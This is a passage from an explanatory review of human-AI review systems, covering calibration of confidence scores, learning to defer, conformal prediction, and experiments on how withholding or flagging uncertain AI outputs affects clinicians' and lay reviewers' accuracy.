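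Joint training also causes a problem if the software is meant to advise reviewers as well as send them cases. The model specialises in the cases it keeps and gets little or no training on the ones it defers, so its suggestions on deferred cases are close to worthless. It also can't decide those cases well if the reviewers are unavailable.

Most of these systems also assume that a reviewer's accuracy stays the same all day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists in which specificity, the share of healthy cases that readers correctly clear, was 83 percent in the early morning and 72 percent in the late morning. Their own system tracks whether the reviewer's recent decisions were right and sends the reviewer fewer cases when they were not. It beat ordinary learning to defer in experiments, but the reviewers were simulated, and a real version would need someone to check the reviewer's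 decisions soon after they were made.

Routing also gives reviewers an unrepresentative mix of cases. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested a plain confidence threshold and two forms of learning to defer on chest X-rays, where the rarer class made up about 3 percent of the training images. Each system deferred about a tenth of all X-rays, but between 38 and 48 percent of those in the rarer class. Deferring more of the rarer class isn't necessarily a fault, because that class is often the one that matters and the model has seen too few examples to be trusted on it.

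### Whether the scores mean what they seem to mean

Chow's rule requires a score of 0.8 to mean an 80 percent chance of being right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, showed that neural networks' scores often don't have this meaning. A network that chooses between two labels first produces a raw number for each, say 4 and 1. The softmax function then turns these into positive numbers that add up to 1, here 0.95 and 0.05. Nothing in this calculation makes the results match how often the network is right, even though they look like probabilities.

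Guo and colleagues compared a five-layer network of a 1990s design with a modern 110-layer network on the same pictures. The old network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The modern network was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy. This is partly because, once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, further training can still lower the loss by raising the network's confidence in them. In one of their runs, this extra training made the confidence estimates worse but cut errors on new pictures from 29 to 27 percent, so an engineer who cares mainly about accuracy would keep training.

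The usual way to measure calibration is to sort outputs into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A plot of the two is a reliability diagram, and a perfectly calibrated system follows the diagonal. The expected calibration error condenses the plot into one number:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of outputs in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose the building software keeps 8,000 labels with an average score of 0.99 and sends 2,000 with an average score of 0.80 to a person. If 95 percent of the kept labels and 70 percent of the sent labels are right, the average scores are too high by 0.04 and 0.10. With each group treated as one bin, the calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by each group's share of the labels, or 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.052.

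Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling, a very simple fix, worked well on most of their datasets. It divides all the raw numbers by a constant, which engineers choose using labelled examples held back from training. For example, dividing 4 and 1 by 2 lowers the top score from 0.95 to 0.82. Overconfidence is also not inevitable in large networks. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reported that some newer model families were both highly accurate and well calibrated.

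Better calibration doesn't necessarily improve routing. If temperature scaling lowered every score in the building example but kept the order, the 2,000 lowest would be the same 2,000 buildings, and the same 400 errors would be missed. Rabanser and Papernot confirmed this on real pictures, where temperature scaling improved calibration but hardly changed how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones. Calibration matters more when an agency uses a fixed threshold such as 0.8, because inflated scores then let through many labels that should have gone to a person.

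A system can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for routing. If the software gave each of its 10,000 labels a score of 0.90, its calibration error would be zero, but the scores wouldn't help in choosing which 2,000 to review. The Brier score partly corrects for this. It averages the squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Software that gave every label 0.90 would get a Brier score of 0.09. If it instead gave 0.95 to 8,000 labels and 0.70 to the other 2,000, it would get 0.08, although it would be equally well calibrated in both cases.

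### Asking a language model how sure it is

Companies that sell language models often don't give users access to the models' internal probabilities. Users can instead ask a model to rate its confidence as a number, but the model generates that number as text, like the rest of its output.

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that eleven models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, stated an average confidence of 88 percent but had an accuracy of 79 percent. Higher confidence went with higher accuracy, but the models were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. In one test, they guessed the age at which a person would die and gave the chance that the guess was close enough. In the hardest version, where the guess had to be within one year, they gave an average chance of 34 percent when the true chance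 was about 10 percent. Overconfidence on hard questions is unhelpful for routing, which depends on hard cases getting low scores.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Someone who guessed at random and always stated 25 percent would get a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. They also report that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but the evidence for this is thin, since its Brier score matched the winner's to three decimal places. The contrast at the other end is more telling. The weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, put nearly all its answers either near 25 percent or above 80, and scored 0.367.

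A confidence threshold can work much better for one model than for another. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports an audit in which six models answered 41 questions about a set of financial documents, three times each. This Sánchez works for the company Toryx and is not the reviewer of clinical reasoning cited earlier. With only the relevant documents available, GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of at least 90 for all 123 of its answers, and 21 of them were wrong. Sending answers with scores below 90 to a person would therefore have sent none. Claude Fable 5's scores varied more, and the same threshold would have sent 26 of its 123 answers, including 8 of its 13 wrong ones. The numbers are small, and the automatic grader sometimes marked right answers wrong, so these results illustrate the difference between the models but don't measure it precisely.

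Stated confidence can also be misleading. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, a 2026 case study, asked six leading models to identify a teenager's writing. For five of them, confidence either had no relation to correctness or tended to be higher when the model was wrong. Sending these models' low-confidence answers to a person would have caught errors no better than chance, or worse. This was one unusual task, and Michael and colleagues' broader tests give a better idea of what is typical. Still, the result is a good reason for an organisation to test any routing rule on its own cases, with known answers, before relying on it.

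### Other signals of doubt

An ensemble averages the outputs of several models trained separately on the same task. Where the models disagree, the average score drops. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments, ensembles of five networks improved the ranking of right and wrong answers more than any other method they tried, because averaging can change the order of cases and rescaling a single model's scores mostly can't. The drawback is having to train and run five networks.

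Agreement between models is weaker evidence that an answer is correct when the models tend to make the same mistakes. The Toryx audit found that models from six companies tended to fail on the same questions when irrelevant documents surrounded the evidence. At least four of the six failed on 47 percent of the questions that at least one model got wrong. A provisional rescoring that corrected some of the grader's mistakes lowered that figure to 14 percent, so the size of the overlap is very uncertain, but the failures were positively correlated under both scorings.

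Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels that is likely to contain the right one. Paat and Shen (2025), in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, describe the standard construction. Suppose that an agency grades buildings as undamaged, damaged or destroyed, wants the set to include the true grade 90 percent of the time, and has 999 buildings whose true grade it knows. The steps are:

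1. For each of these buildings, compute 1 minus the probability that the software gave to the true grade. A high number means that the software was badly wrong.
2. Sort the 999 numbers from low to high and take the 900th. Say it is 0.70.
3. For each new building, keep every grade whose probability is at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.

A building with probabilities of 0.93, 0.05 and 0.02 gets a set with one grade, while one with 0.62, 0.33 and 0.05 gets a set with two, "undamaged or damaged". The agency can refer any building whose set has more than one grade. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) combines such sets with a separate decision about which cases to refer, and *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses them to provide guarantees on the error rate of a system that can decline to answer.

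The guarantee holds on average over all buildings, so sets with a single grade, which nobody would review, could be wrong more than 10 percent of the time. It also requires the new buildings to resemble the 999.

### Where confident errors come from

Some confident errors are unavoidable even with excellent scores, as with the house whose ground floor had collapsed under an intact roof. If one in twenty houses that look whole from above has this kind of damage, the correct score for "undamaged" is 0.95 for all twenty, and better scoring would not identify the damaged one.

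Other high-confidence errors come from something the model has learned wrongly. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) applied temperature scaling to every classifier before looking for these errors, so that the ones it found would reflect systematic faults and not just inflated confidence scores. A damage classifier might, for instance, have learned to treat blue tarpaulins as a sign of damage because they were common in its training images. It would then confidently misclassify market stalls with blue covers as damaged.

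The risk is greatest when conditions differ from the training data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a system to withhold a prediction: ambiguity, where a case falls between two labels, and novelty, where the case is unlike anything in the training data. An ordinary confidence score detects ambiguity much better than novelty. Softmax divides 100 percent among the labels used in training, so it can't show that none of them fits. After a flood, a model trained on earthquake damage may confidently label a house with an intact roof and a ruined interior as "undamaged".

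Rabanser and Papernot tested this with artificially corrupted photographs and with a cancer-detection task whose test images came from a different hospital. As conditions moved further from the training data, the scores got worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and the classifiers became "over-confidently wrong". The Toryx audit found a similar pattern on a smaller scale. When Claude Fable 5 had only the relevant documents, 95 percent of the answers it gave with a confidence of 90 or more were right. With irrelevant documents mixed in, 89 percent were right, though the average confidence of those answers fell by only one point.

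The usual fixes give little protection here. Guo and colleagues state that their calibration methods assume the test data come from the same source as the data used to tune them, but a disaster is often the first of its kind in a place. An agency that always routes the 2,000 lowest scores to people would also see nothing unusual, because the number routed would not change. It would need to separately measure how much the new images differ from the old ones, or have people check a sample of the confident labels.

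### The reviewer in the calculations

Most of these methods assume that a reviewer gives the same answer to a case however it arrives. Madras and colleagues, for example, treat the reviewer as a fixed function. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, describe how this assumption enters the usual evaluations. Researchers collect decisions on all the cases from people and from the AI separately. They then simulate the combined system by using the AI's answer for cases the system would have kept and the person's answer for cases it would have deferred. The reviewers therefore never learn that the AI was unsure and passed a case to them.

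*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) noted that most earlier work had made this assumption, and both it and Jabbour and colleagues tested the assumption with real people. If the assumption is wrong, a simulation can overstate the benefit of sending uncertain outputs to reviewers. In the building example, suppose that reviewers working without software mislabelled 15 percent of the 2,000 uncertain buildings. A simulation would then predict 700 errors on the final map, 400 from the software and 300 from the reviewers, compared with 1,000 from the software alone. If knowing that the software was unsure raised the reviewers' error rate to 25 percent, the real total would be 900, and two thirds of the predicted benefit would be lost.

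## Do people decide better when uncertain outputs are withheld from them?

Simulations of withholding usually assume that people decide a case the same way whether software hides an uncertain output from them or they have no software at all. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with hospital clinicians in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*. Seeing wrong predictions made the clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and hiding those predictions recovered most of the lost accuracy. But when the predictions were hidden, the clinicians missed more of their patients' conditions, and left more conditions untreated, than when they worked without AI.

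### The experiment

The 259 participants worked in nine US states and treated patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot supply the body with enough oxygen. Three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). A patient may have any combination of them, so each case required three separate diagnoses. The clinicians read a real patient's history, examination notes, laboratory results and chest X-ray, and rated how likely each cause was from 0 to 100. They then chose whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, intravenous diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD. The researchers marked the answers against the judgement of at least four physicians who had reviewed each patient's medical record.

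The AI was a real model that made 135 predictions, three for each of 45 patients, and got 75 percent of them right. The researchers picked out 28 of these predictions, nearly all of them wrong, from 23 of the patients. The main results are about the clinicians' decisions on those 28.

Each clinician judged nine patients, the first three without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned clinicians to two groups. The 125 clinicians in one group saw every prediction. The 134 in the other saw the same display, except that the message "the model defers to you" replaced any of the 28 bad predictions.

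Suppose a patient has both pneumonia and heart failure, and the model detects only the pneumonia. The first group might see scores of 85 for pneumonia, 20 for heart failure and 10 for COPD. The second group would see the same scores for pneumonia and COPD, but the message in place of the score for heart failure. Before they could start, clinicians in the second group had to correctly identify what the message meant, which was that the tool might or might not have diagnosed the condition and that they should judge for themselves.

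### Fewer false alarms, more missed conditions

| Decisions on the 28 predictions | No AI | Bad predictions shown | Bad predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Absent conditions that clinicians diagnosed (false positives) | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Present conditions that clinicians missed (false negatives) | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% | 53% | 58% |
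| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 38% | 53% | 40% |

Bad predictions lowered the accuracy of diagnoses by 10 points, and withholding uncertain predictions recovered 8 of them. For treatment decisions, which affect the patient more directly, withholding recovered only 5 of the 11 points lost.

All of the recovery in diagnosis came from fewer false positives. Clinicians who saw the bad predictions diagnosed 43 percent of the absent conditions, and those who saw the message diagnosed 21 percent. The message did not help with conditions that patients did have. Missed treatments were 35 percent more common with the message than without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, a 2026 revision of the paper under a new title, reports that clinicians missed 31 percent of needed treatments without AI, 41 percent when shown the bad predictions and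 42 percent when shown the message. Hiding the wrong predictions therefore did not reduce missed treatments. The revision's other treatment figures are within three points of those in the table, with accuracy at 62, 50 and 55 percent and false positives at 40, 55 and 41 percent, in the same order.

A clinician can make fewer false alarms and more misses just by demanding stronger evidence before diagnosing anything. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates this kind of caution from the ability to tell the sick from the healthy. It measures the ability as:

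d′ = z(share of present conditions detected) − z(share of absent conditions diagnosed)

Here z converts a share into the matching position on a bell curve, and a d′ of 0 means guessing. For diagnosis, the published averages give a d′ of about 0.89 without AI, 0.33 with the bad predictions shown and 0.91 with them withheld. By this rough estimate, withholding fully restored the clinicians' ability to tell who had a condition, and the extra missed diagnoses came from clinicians being less willing to say yes. For treatment decisions, the revised figures give a d′ of about 0.75 without AI, 0.10 with the bad predictions and 0.43 with the message, so withholding seems to have restored only about half of the lost ability.

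Whether a higher bar for diagnosis does harm depends on the illness. Jabbour and colleagues note that a missed diagnosis can delay critical treatment, while a false positive may only lead to unnecessary treatment. A hospital might accept a few more missed diagnoses if the unnecessary treatment were risky enough.

The bad predictions reduced accuracy most among physician assistants and nurse practitioners, who have shorter medical training than physicians and made up about a quarter of the participants. Their diagnostic accuracy was 72 percent without AI, 51 percent with the predictions and 66 percent with the message. For physicians, the figures were 65, 59 and 63 percent. The researchers suggest that the less trained group may have less confidence in their own judgement because they typically work under a physician's supervision. Lack of knowledge seems unlikely to explain their larger drop,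 because without AI this group scored at least as well as the physicians. Both groups missed more conditions with the message than without AI. The researchers did not test any of these differences for statistical significance because the groups were too small.

### How far to trust the comparison

Comparing the two AI groups gives the most direct evidence on withholding, because clinicians were randomly assigned to them. Jabbour and colleagues did not report a significance test for this comparison. They tested each group against the clinicians' work without AI, found that the 10-point fall with bad predictions was significant and the 2-point shortfall with the message was not, and concluded that withholding mitigates the harm. That inference is weaker than it sounds, because one difference can be significant and another not even if the two do not reliably differ. The 95 percent confidence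 intervals for diagnostic accuracy were 46 to 66 percent with the predictions shown and 54 to 73 percent with them withheld. Overlapping intervals do not rule out a real benefit, and an 8-point gain from hiding mostly wrong predictions is quite believable, but its size is very uncertain.

The finding about missed conditions has a different weakness. The cases without AI always came first, so any comparison with them mixes the effect of the AI with the effect of having already worked through three patients. If clinicians become less willing to diagnose or treat as a survey goes on, perhaps because they are tired, missed treatments would rise in both AI groups, as they did, to 41 and 42 percent. This could also explain why diagnostic false positives fell below their starting level among clinicians who saw the message. The results do not show that tiredness was the cause, but the experiment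 had no third group that worked without AI throughout, which would have separated the two effects.

The rise in missed diagnoses, from 39 to 46 percent, was not statistically significant, though the rise in missed treatments was. Diagnosis was the main outcome in the study's registered plan.

The appendix reports two problems with the survey data, neither of which looks serious. A fault in how the survey chose cases meant that some clinicians saw the same patient twice, first without AI and later with it. A clinician who remembered the patient might simply have repeated the first answer, which would make the AI's influence look smaller than it was. The researchers reran the analysis without the second encounters, found no effect on the results, and kept those responses. They also discarded 13 responses from people who had finished unusually fast at an odd hour and did not reply when asked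 to confirm their medical training.

A larger limit is the small number of patients. Each of the experiment's three conditions produced roughly 460 to 490 decisions, but all concerned the same 28 predictions about 23 patients. The balance of errors might well have been different with another 23 patients.

### A better router than a confidence score could be

Jabbour and colleagues chose the 28 predictions by hand, knowing the right answers, so that they could study how people react to a missing output without also testing how well a machine picks the outputs to hide. As a result, about 90 percent of the predictions they withheld were wrong.

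A well-calibrated confidence score could not do that. Each prediction answered a yes-or-no question, and a calibrated system that picks the likelier of two answers is always at least 50 percent confident, so at most half of its least confident predictions are wrong. The invented building software from earlier is a more typical case. Of its 2,000 labels with the lowest scores, 1,400 were right, so a router that withheld them would mostly withhold good advice.

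The experiment also gives an idea of what good advice is worth. On the 107 predictions that stayed on view for everyone, which were 91 percent right, clinicians made 80 percent of diagnoses correctly without AI. With the predictions, the two groups scored 85 and 86 percent. Hiding a bad prediction therefore gained about 8 points of accuracy, and hiding a good one would lose about 5. If a share w of the withheld predictions is wrong, withholding raises accuracy only when:

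8 × w > 5 × (1 − w), or w > 38 percent

If 30 percent of the withheld predictions were wrong and 70 percent were right, as with the building software, clinicians who reacted like these would do slightly worse than if they saw every prediction. The system should hide a prediction only if its chance of being right is below about 62 percent. For yes-or-no questions, that range is fairly narrow, from 50 to 62 percent. The calculation is crude because the gain and the loss come from different patients and neither figure is precise. It also assumes that a clinician who reads "the model defers to you" about an easy case does as well as one who has no AI.

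Even the unfiltered AI was probably better than none. Weighting the two sets of predictions by their share of the 135 gives a diagnostic accuracy of about 77 percent without AI, 79 percent with every prediction shown and 81 percent with the bad ones withheld. For an organisation deciding whether to withhold outputs, the relevant comparison is with showing all of them, and the near-perfect router improved on that by about two points.

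### How people read a missing output

If the message caused the extra misses, clinicians must not have treated it simply as an absence of advice. Jabbour and colleagues think some may have taken it to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had passed the check on what it meant. Remembering to apply the right definition to the sixth patient is harder than choosing it from a list.

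They also suggest availability bias, the tendency to judge things as more likely when they come to mind easily. In the hypothetical case of the patient with two conditions, the screen shows the score of 85 for pneumonia but nothing for heart failure, so the clinician may treat only the pneumonia. This could happen only where a system makes several predictions about one case and hides some of them. A damage map with a single label per house has no other prediction about that house to distract the reviewer.

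Their last suggestion is that the message made cases seem harder and pushed clinicians into slow, analytic thinking, which some research links to more diagnostic errors. This is the least convincing of their explanations. On a scale of 1 to 4, clinicians' average difficulty rating rose only from 1.17 without AI to 1.27 with the message. Slow thinking also doesn't explain why clinicians made more of one kind of diagnostic error and fewer of the other.

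If a system tends to abstain on patients who have a certain condition, clinicians can reasonably take an abstention as evidence for that condition. The published figures suggest that this was the case here. About half of the 28 hidden predictions concerned a condition that the patient had, compared with probably about a third of all 135. A clinician who drew an inference from the message should therefore have become more willing to diagnose, but on average the clinicians became less willing. They could not have known that a hidden prediction made the condition more likely, because nobody told them how often patients with a hidden prediction turned out to be ill. A hospital that withholds outputs could measure that rate and tell its staff.

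Withholding some outputs can also change how people treat the advice they do get. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 online participants eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's response and could then switch. One group got advice every time. The other group saw "No advice available." instead on two randomly chosen decisions. Both groups got advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers counted how often people switched to the AI's recommendation.

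The 30 percent of participants who rated their financial skills highest followed the AI's advice in 53.3 percent of responses if it had sometimes abstained, compared with 38.2 percent if it never had. The rest followed it in 68.1 percent of responses with abstention and 73.4 percent without, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants' reaction to abstention depended on how good they thought they were at the task, and their actual skill did not predict it.

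Advice was withheld at random, so its absence gave no clue to the right answer, yet it still affected what people did several minutes later. The self-rated experts who always got advice seem to have tired of it. On decisions they had first got wrong, their acceptance of advice fell from 57 to 41 percent over the session, while acceptance held roughly steady among those who occasionally got none. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to the mental effort of weighing every recommendation, but in their own analysis lower reported effort accounted for only about 2 points of a 15-point difference.

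It is unclear what this result means for automation bias. All the advice in the experiment was sound, so higher acceptance meant less under-reliance. But people who have become more receptive may also accept more wrong advice, and the experiment could not test this because it included none. It also did not measure how well people decided when the advice was missing, which Jabbour and colleagues set out to do.

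### What simulations predicted

Before this experiment, much of the case for withholding came from calculations. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, based their calculations on real readings. Forty clinicians checked 200 knee scans for a torn anterior cruciate ligament, which helps stabilise the knee. Each clinician read all the scans twice, two weeks apart, once with an AI's diagnosis and once without. Their accuracy was 87.2 percent without the AI and 96.4 percent with it.

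Clinicians still made 290 mistakes with the AI. In 132 of these (45.5 percent), the AI was wrong and the clinician had read the scan correctly alone, which Wang and colleagues count as automation bias. When the AI was wrong, clinicians gave up about a quarter of their correct readings. The display had shown the AI's confidence, and the researchers had warned everyone about low scores, but misleading advice was most common where the stated confidence was only 25 percent. In interviews afterwards, clinicians denied that the AI had misled them.

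Wang and colleagues then identified the range of AI scores in which the AI was more likely to mislead a clinician than to correct one. Of the 200 scans, 16 fell in that range. To estimate the effect of hiding the AI's diagnosis for those 16 scans, they replaced each clinician's AI-assisted reading with that clinician's unassisted reading. Cases of automation bias fell by 41.7 percent, from 132 to 77.

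The number of mistakes fell much less, from 290 to 265, or 8.6 percent. Most mistakes made with the AI had causes other than automation bias, and hiding its output also removed 27 of the 833 corrections the AI had prompted. When the AI is this helpful, withholding could remove a good part of the bias but raise a patient's chance of a correct diagnosis only from 96.4 to 96.7 percent. The estimate is probably also a little generous, because the researchers chose the range of scores using the same readings they then tested it on.

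By substituting unaided readings, the simulation assumes that doctors who know the AI has withheld its output perform the same as doctors who never had an AI. In the clinician experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, accuracy with a message that the AI had withheld its output was 2 points lower than without AI for diagnosis and 6 points lower for treatment. The simulation saves 25 mistakes across 640 readings (16 scans, each read by 40 clinicians), so the saving would disappear if the message caused errors on an extra 4 percent of readings. A loss of 2 points would use up half of the saving, and a loss of 6 would turn it into a net harm. The true loss on knee scans might be zero, since each scan raised only one question and the 2-point difference was well within chance. But the simulated benefit is so small that whether withholding helps depends on this assumption.

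Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, simulated the clinicians too. They used emergency department records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. One AI model predicted at triage which patients would die or need intensive care, and another predicted at discharge which would return within 30 days. A second program, the auditor, learned to recognise predictions that were likely to be wrong or highly uncertain, and the system hid those.

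The simulated clinicians started with the decisions that real clinicians had recorded, and changed them only when the AI predicted that a patient was worse off than the decision implied, because earlier studies had found doctors reluctant to dismiss a warning. In those cases, they always accepted the prediction if the patient was elderly, had a severe complaint, took many medicines or had at least five chronic conditions, and accepted it a fifth of the time for everyone else. If the system hid a prediction, they kept the recorded decision.

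Brown and colleagues scored each arrangement by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the bad outcome ranks above a randomly chosen patient without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. They tried three auditors, and the last column gives the best of the three results, which makes withholding look slightly better than it is.

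| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | All predictions shown | Best version of withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.784 |
| Triage, Beth Israel | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.811 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.914 |
| Discharge, Beth Israel | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.917 |

Withholding uncertain predictions worked better than showing every prediction only at discharge, where the clinicians were better than the AI. At triage, where the AI was better, withholding deprived clinicians of useful warnings. Withholding beat every alternative only for discharge at Vanderbilt. For discharge in Boston, the hospital would have done best to switch the AI off. When the researchers substituted an artificial model that was right 95 percent of the time, showing every prediction beat every version of withholding in all four cases, though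 at triage the model alone scored slightly higher.

Some auditors achieved their results by withholding many of the AI's predictions. At Vanderbilt, one version of withholding scored exactly the same at discharge as the clinicians alone, presumably because the auditor had suppressed nearly every prediction that could have changed a decision. Withholding that much would remove automation bias, but it would also leave no reason to use the AI.

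Brown and colleagues also checked whether withholding uncertain predictions would serve patients of some races, ages or sexes worse than others. With the realistic models, withholding was often fairer than showing every prediction. But where the clinicians were more accurate than the AI, they were at least as fair working alone.

In the simulation, the AI can only make clinicians more worried, so it can cause false alarms but never a missed patient. This approximates the diagnoses in the clinician experiment fairly well, since bad predictions raised false positives by 16 points and misses by only 5. It fits the treatment decisions less well, since misses there rose by 10 points. The simulation also assumes that a hidden prediction never affects a clinician, so it cannot reproduce the extra missed treatments that occurred when real clinicians saw the message.

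That gap could be wider in an emergency department than in a survey. Many warning systems show nothing when they detect no danger, so unless the hospital marks hidden predictions, a nurse cannot tell whether the system found no danger or withheld a warning. This makes omission errors more likely. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model how staff interpret a missing alert. They add that staff who learn that the system hides its weak predictions may trust the remaining ones too much. They propose a trial in which one group of clinicians sees every prediction, another has some withheld, and a third has no AI. The trial would also supply the comparison group that the clinician experiment lacked.

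## What should the reviewer of an uncertain case be shown?

In the clinician experiment, participants saw only the message "the model defers to you" when the prediction was hidden. A reviewer could instead see the uncertain output alone, the output with a confidence score, or the output only after making a first judgement. In most experiments on these choices, displays that help people resist wrong outputs also tend to make them reject more correct ones, so overall accuracy changes little.

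### A notice, a prediction or both

Bondi, Koster and colleagues compared four displays in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, using photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. About seven in ten such photographs contain no animal, because heat or wind set off the camera. A group of AI models scored each photograph from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to contain an animal, and the system deferred to a person when the score fell in a middle band. The researchers set the band so that about 1 percent of photographs went to people. They estimated that reviewing these would take at most about 3 hours a month, compared with 302 hours for all the photographs. The AI was right on 97.8 percent of the photographs it kept and 57.7 percent of those it deferred.

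The researchers then asked 198 online participants whether each of 80 deferred photographs contained an animal. Every participant saw 20 photographs with each display. Nobody told them that the AI had deferred on all 80.

| What participants saw | Correct answers | Design it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Neither message | 58.4% | Review with no information from the AI |
| Only a notice that the AI had deferred | 61.9% | Withholding |
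| Only the AI's prediction | about 56.6% | All outputs shown, no flags |
| Both the notice and the prediction | about 59% | Flagging |

The last two figures are calculated from averages that Bondi and colleagues published. Accuracy averaged 57.8 percent across the displays that included the prediction and 60.2 percent across those that did not.

The notice alone worked best. Bondi and colleagues suggest that participants took it as a sign of a difficult photograph and concentrated harder, but had no timing data to check this. The clinicians gained nothing from a similar message. One difference is that each photograph raised a single question, so no other prediction on the screen competed for attention. Another is that the notice appeared on only half of the photographs, so it could set them apart from the rest. In a real review queue, every case would carry the notice, and people might soon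 stop paying attention to it.

The two displays with a prediction give a fair test of flagging, because people judged the same uncertain outputs with and without a mark. On photographs that the AI got wrong, participants who saw only the prediction were right 41.9 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. With the notice beside the prediction, accuracy rose to about 50 percent. The mark therefore helped people resist wrong outputs. It also seems to have made them discount right ones, since the averages imply that accuracy on photographs the AI got right was about 67 percent with the mark and 71 percent without it. Overall accuracy was about 3 points higher when the prediction was hidden than when it was marked.

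The size of the harm depends on how the researchers chose the photographs. They balanced the sample so that the AI was right on exactly half. Compared with neither message, the prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 points where the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 points where the AI was wrong. If the AI is right on a share p of the photographs, the average effect is:

5.1 × p − 8.7 × (1 − p)

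This is positive only when p is above 63 percent. At the AI's real accuracy of 57.7 percent on deferred photographs, showing the prediction would have caused a loss of about 0.7 points, instead of the 1.8 in the balanced sample. The break-even point is close to the 62 percent estimated from the clinicians' decisions, but both estimates are rough and the tasks were very different, so the match may be a coincidence.

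Participants also had reason to expect a better AI, because it had been right on nine of the ten photographs in their practice round. They were all lay people. Two experts who worked with Serengeti photographs took the same survey, and the notice helped both, but the two messages combined somewhat differently than they had for the lay participants. Bondi and colleagues do not expect the exact pattern to hold for other datasets, uses or levels of expertise.

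### People and machines struggle with the same cases

Bondi and colleagues attribute the harm to an overlap between the photographs that are hard for people and those that are hard for the AI, such as photographs of distant or camouflaged animals. When participants saw no prediction, they were right on 66.3 percent of the photographs the AI had got right, but on only 50.5 percent of those it had got wrong, which is no better than chance.

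Because of this overlap, a wrong prediction can do more harm than a right one can do good. Where the AI was right, about 66 of every 100 unaided answers already agreed with it, so only the other 34 could switch to its prediction. About 5 of them did, or 15 percent. Where the AI was wrong, about 51 of every 100 unaided answers disagreed with it, and about 9 of those switched, or 17 percent. By this rough calculation, participants who disagreed with the AI were about as likely to switch to a wrong prediction as to a right one, but more of them disagreed when the AI was wrong.

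Participants also relied on the AI more when they were unsure. Seeing its prediction raised their agreement with it by 11.6 percentage points when they had low confidence in their answers, and by 4.5 points when they had high confidence. A router that sends hard cases to reviewers therefore shows them the AI's least reliable outputs when they are most easily swayed.

The overlap also weakens the common assumption that a reviewer's answer is correct, which matters if an agency uses those answers to count the AI's mistakes or train its next version. If the AI is right on 50 of 100 deferred photographs, a reviewer who performs like these participants and does not see the prediction will agree with about 33 of the AI's 50 right answers and about 25 of its 50 wrong ones. The reviewer therefore confirms about 58 answers, of which 43 percent are wrong, and overturns about 42, of which 40 percent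 were right. On photographs like these, a confirmed answer is only slightly more likely to be right than an unchecked one (57 percent compared with 50 percent).

This problem would not show up in a reviewer's record on ordinary cases. The volunteers who originally labelled Serengeti photographs were individually about 96 percent accurate on a broader sample, measured against their consensus. The participants scored much lower, which must be mainly because the deferred photographs were harder, though having less practice may also have contributed.

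The experiment also treated the consensus of those volunteers as correct, which may exaggerate the overlap. If the consensus missed an animal that the AI and a participant both saw, the AI and the participant would be marked wrong. Bondi and colleagues found only 3 wrong labels in a random sample of 400 training photographs, but the error rate could well be higher among photographs hard enough to defer.

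### A confidence score beside the output

A score gives the reviewer more precise information than a notice. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) tested the effect of showing a score in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, a follow-up to their work with distorted pictures. Each of 135 participants named the objects in 192 pictures, first alone and then after seeing an AI classifier's answer. Some saw only the classifier's top choice, and others saw all 16 options shaded by confidence. Depending on the group, the classifier performed worse than people, about as well, or better.

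With the best classifier, the scores raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14 percent, and people switched to a different answer less often. With the worst, the scores cut those odds by 23 percent, and people switched more often. Someone who would otherwise get 80 of 100 pictures right would get about 82 right with the best classifier's scores and about 75 with the worst classifier's. The scores made no clear difference to accuracy with the middle classifier.

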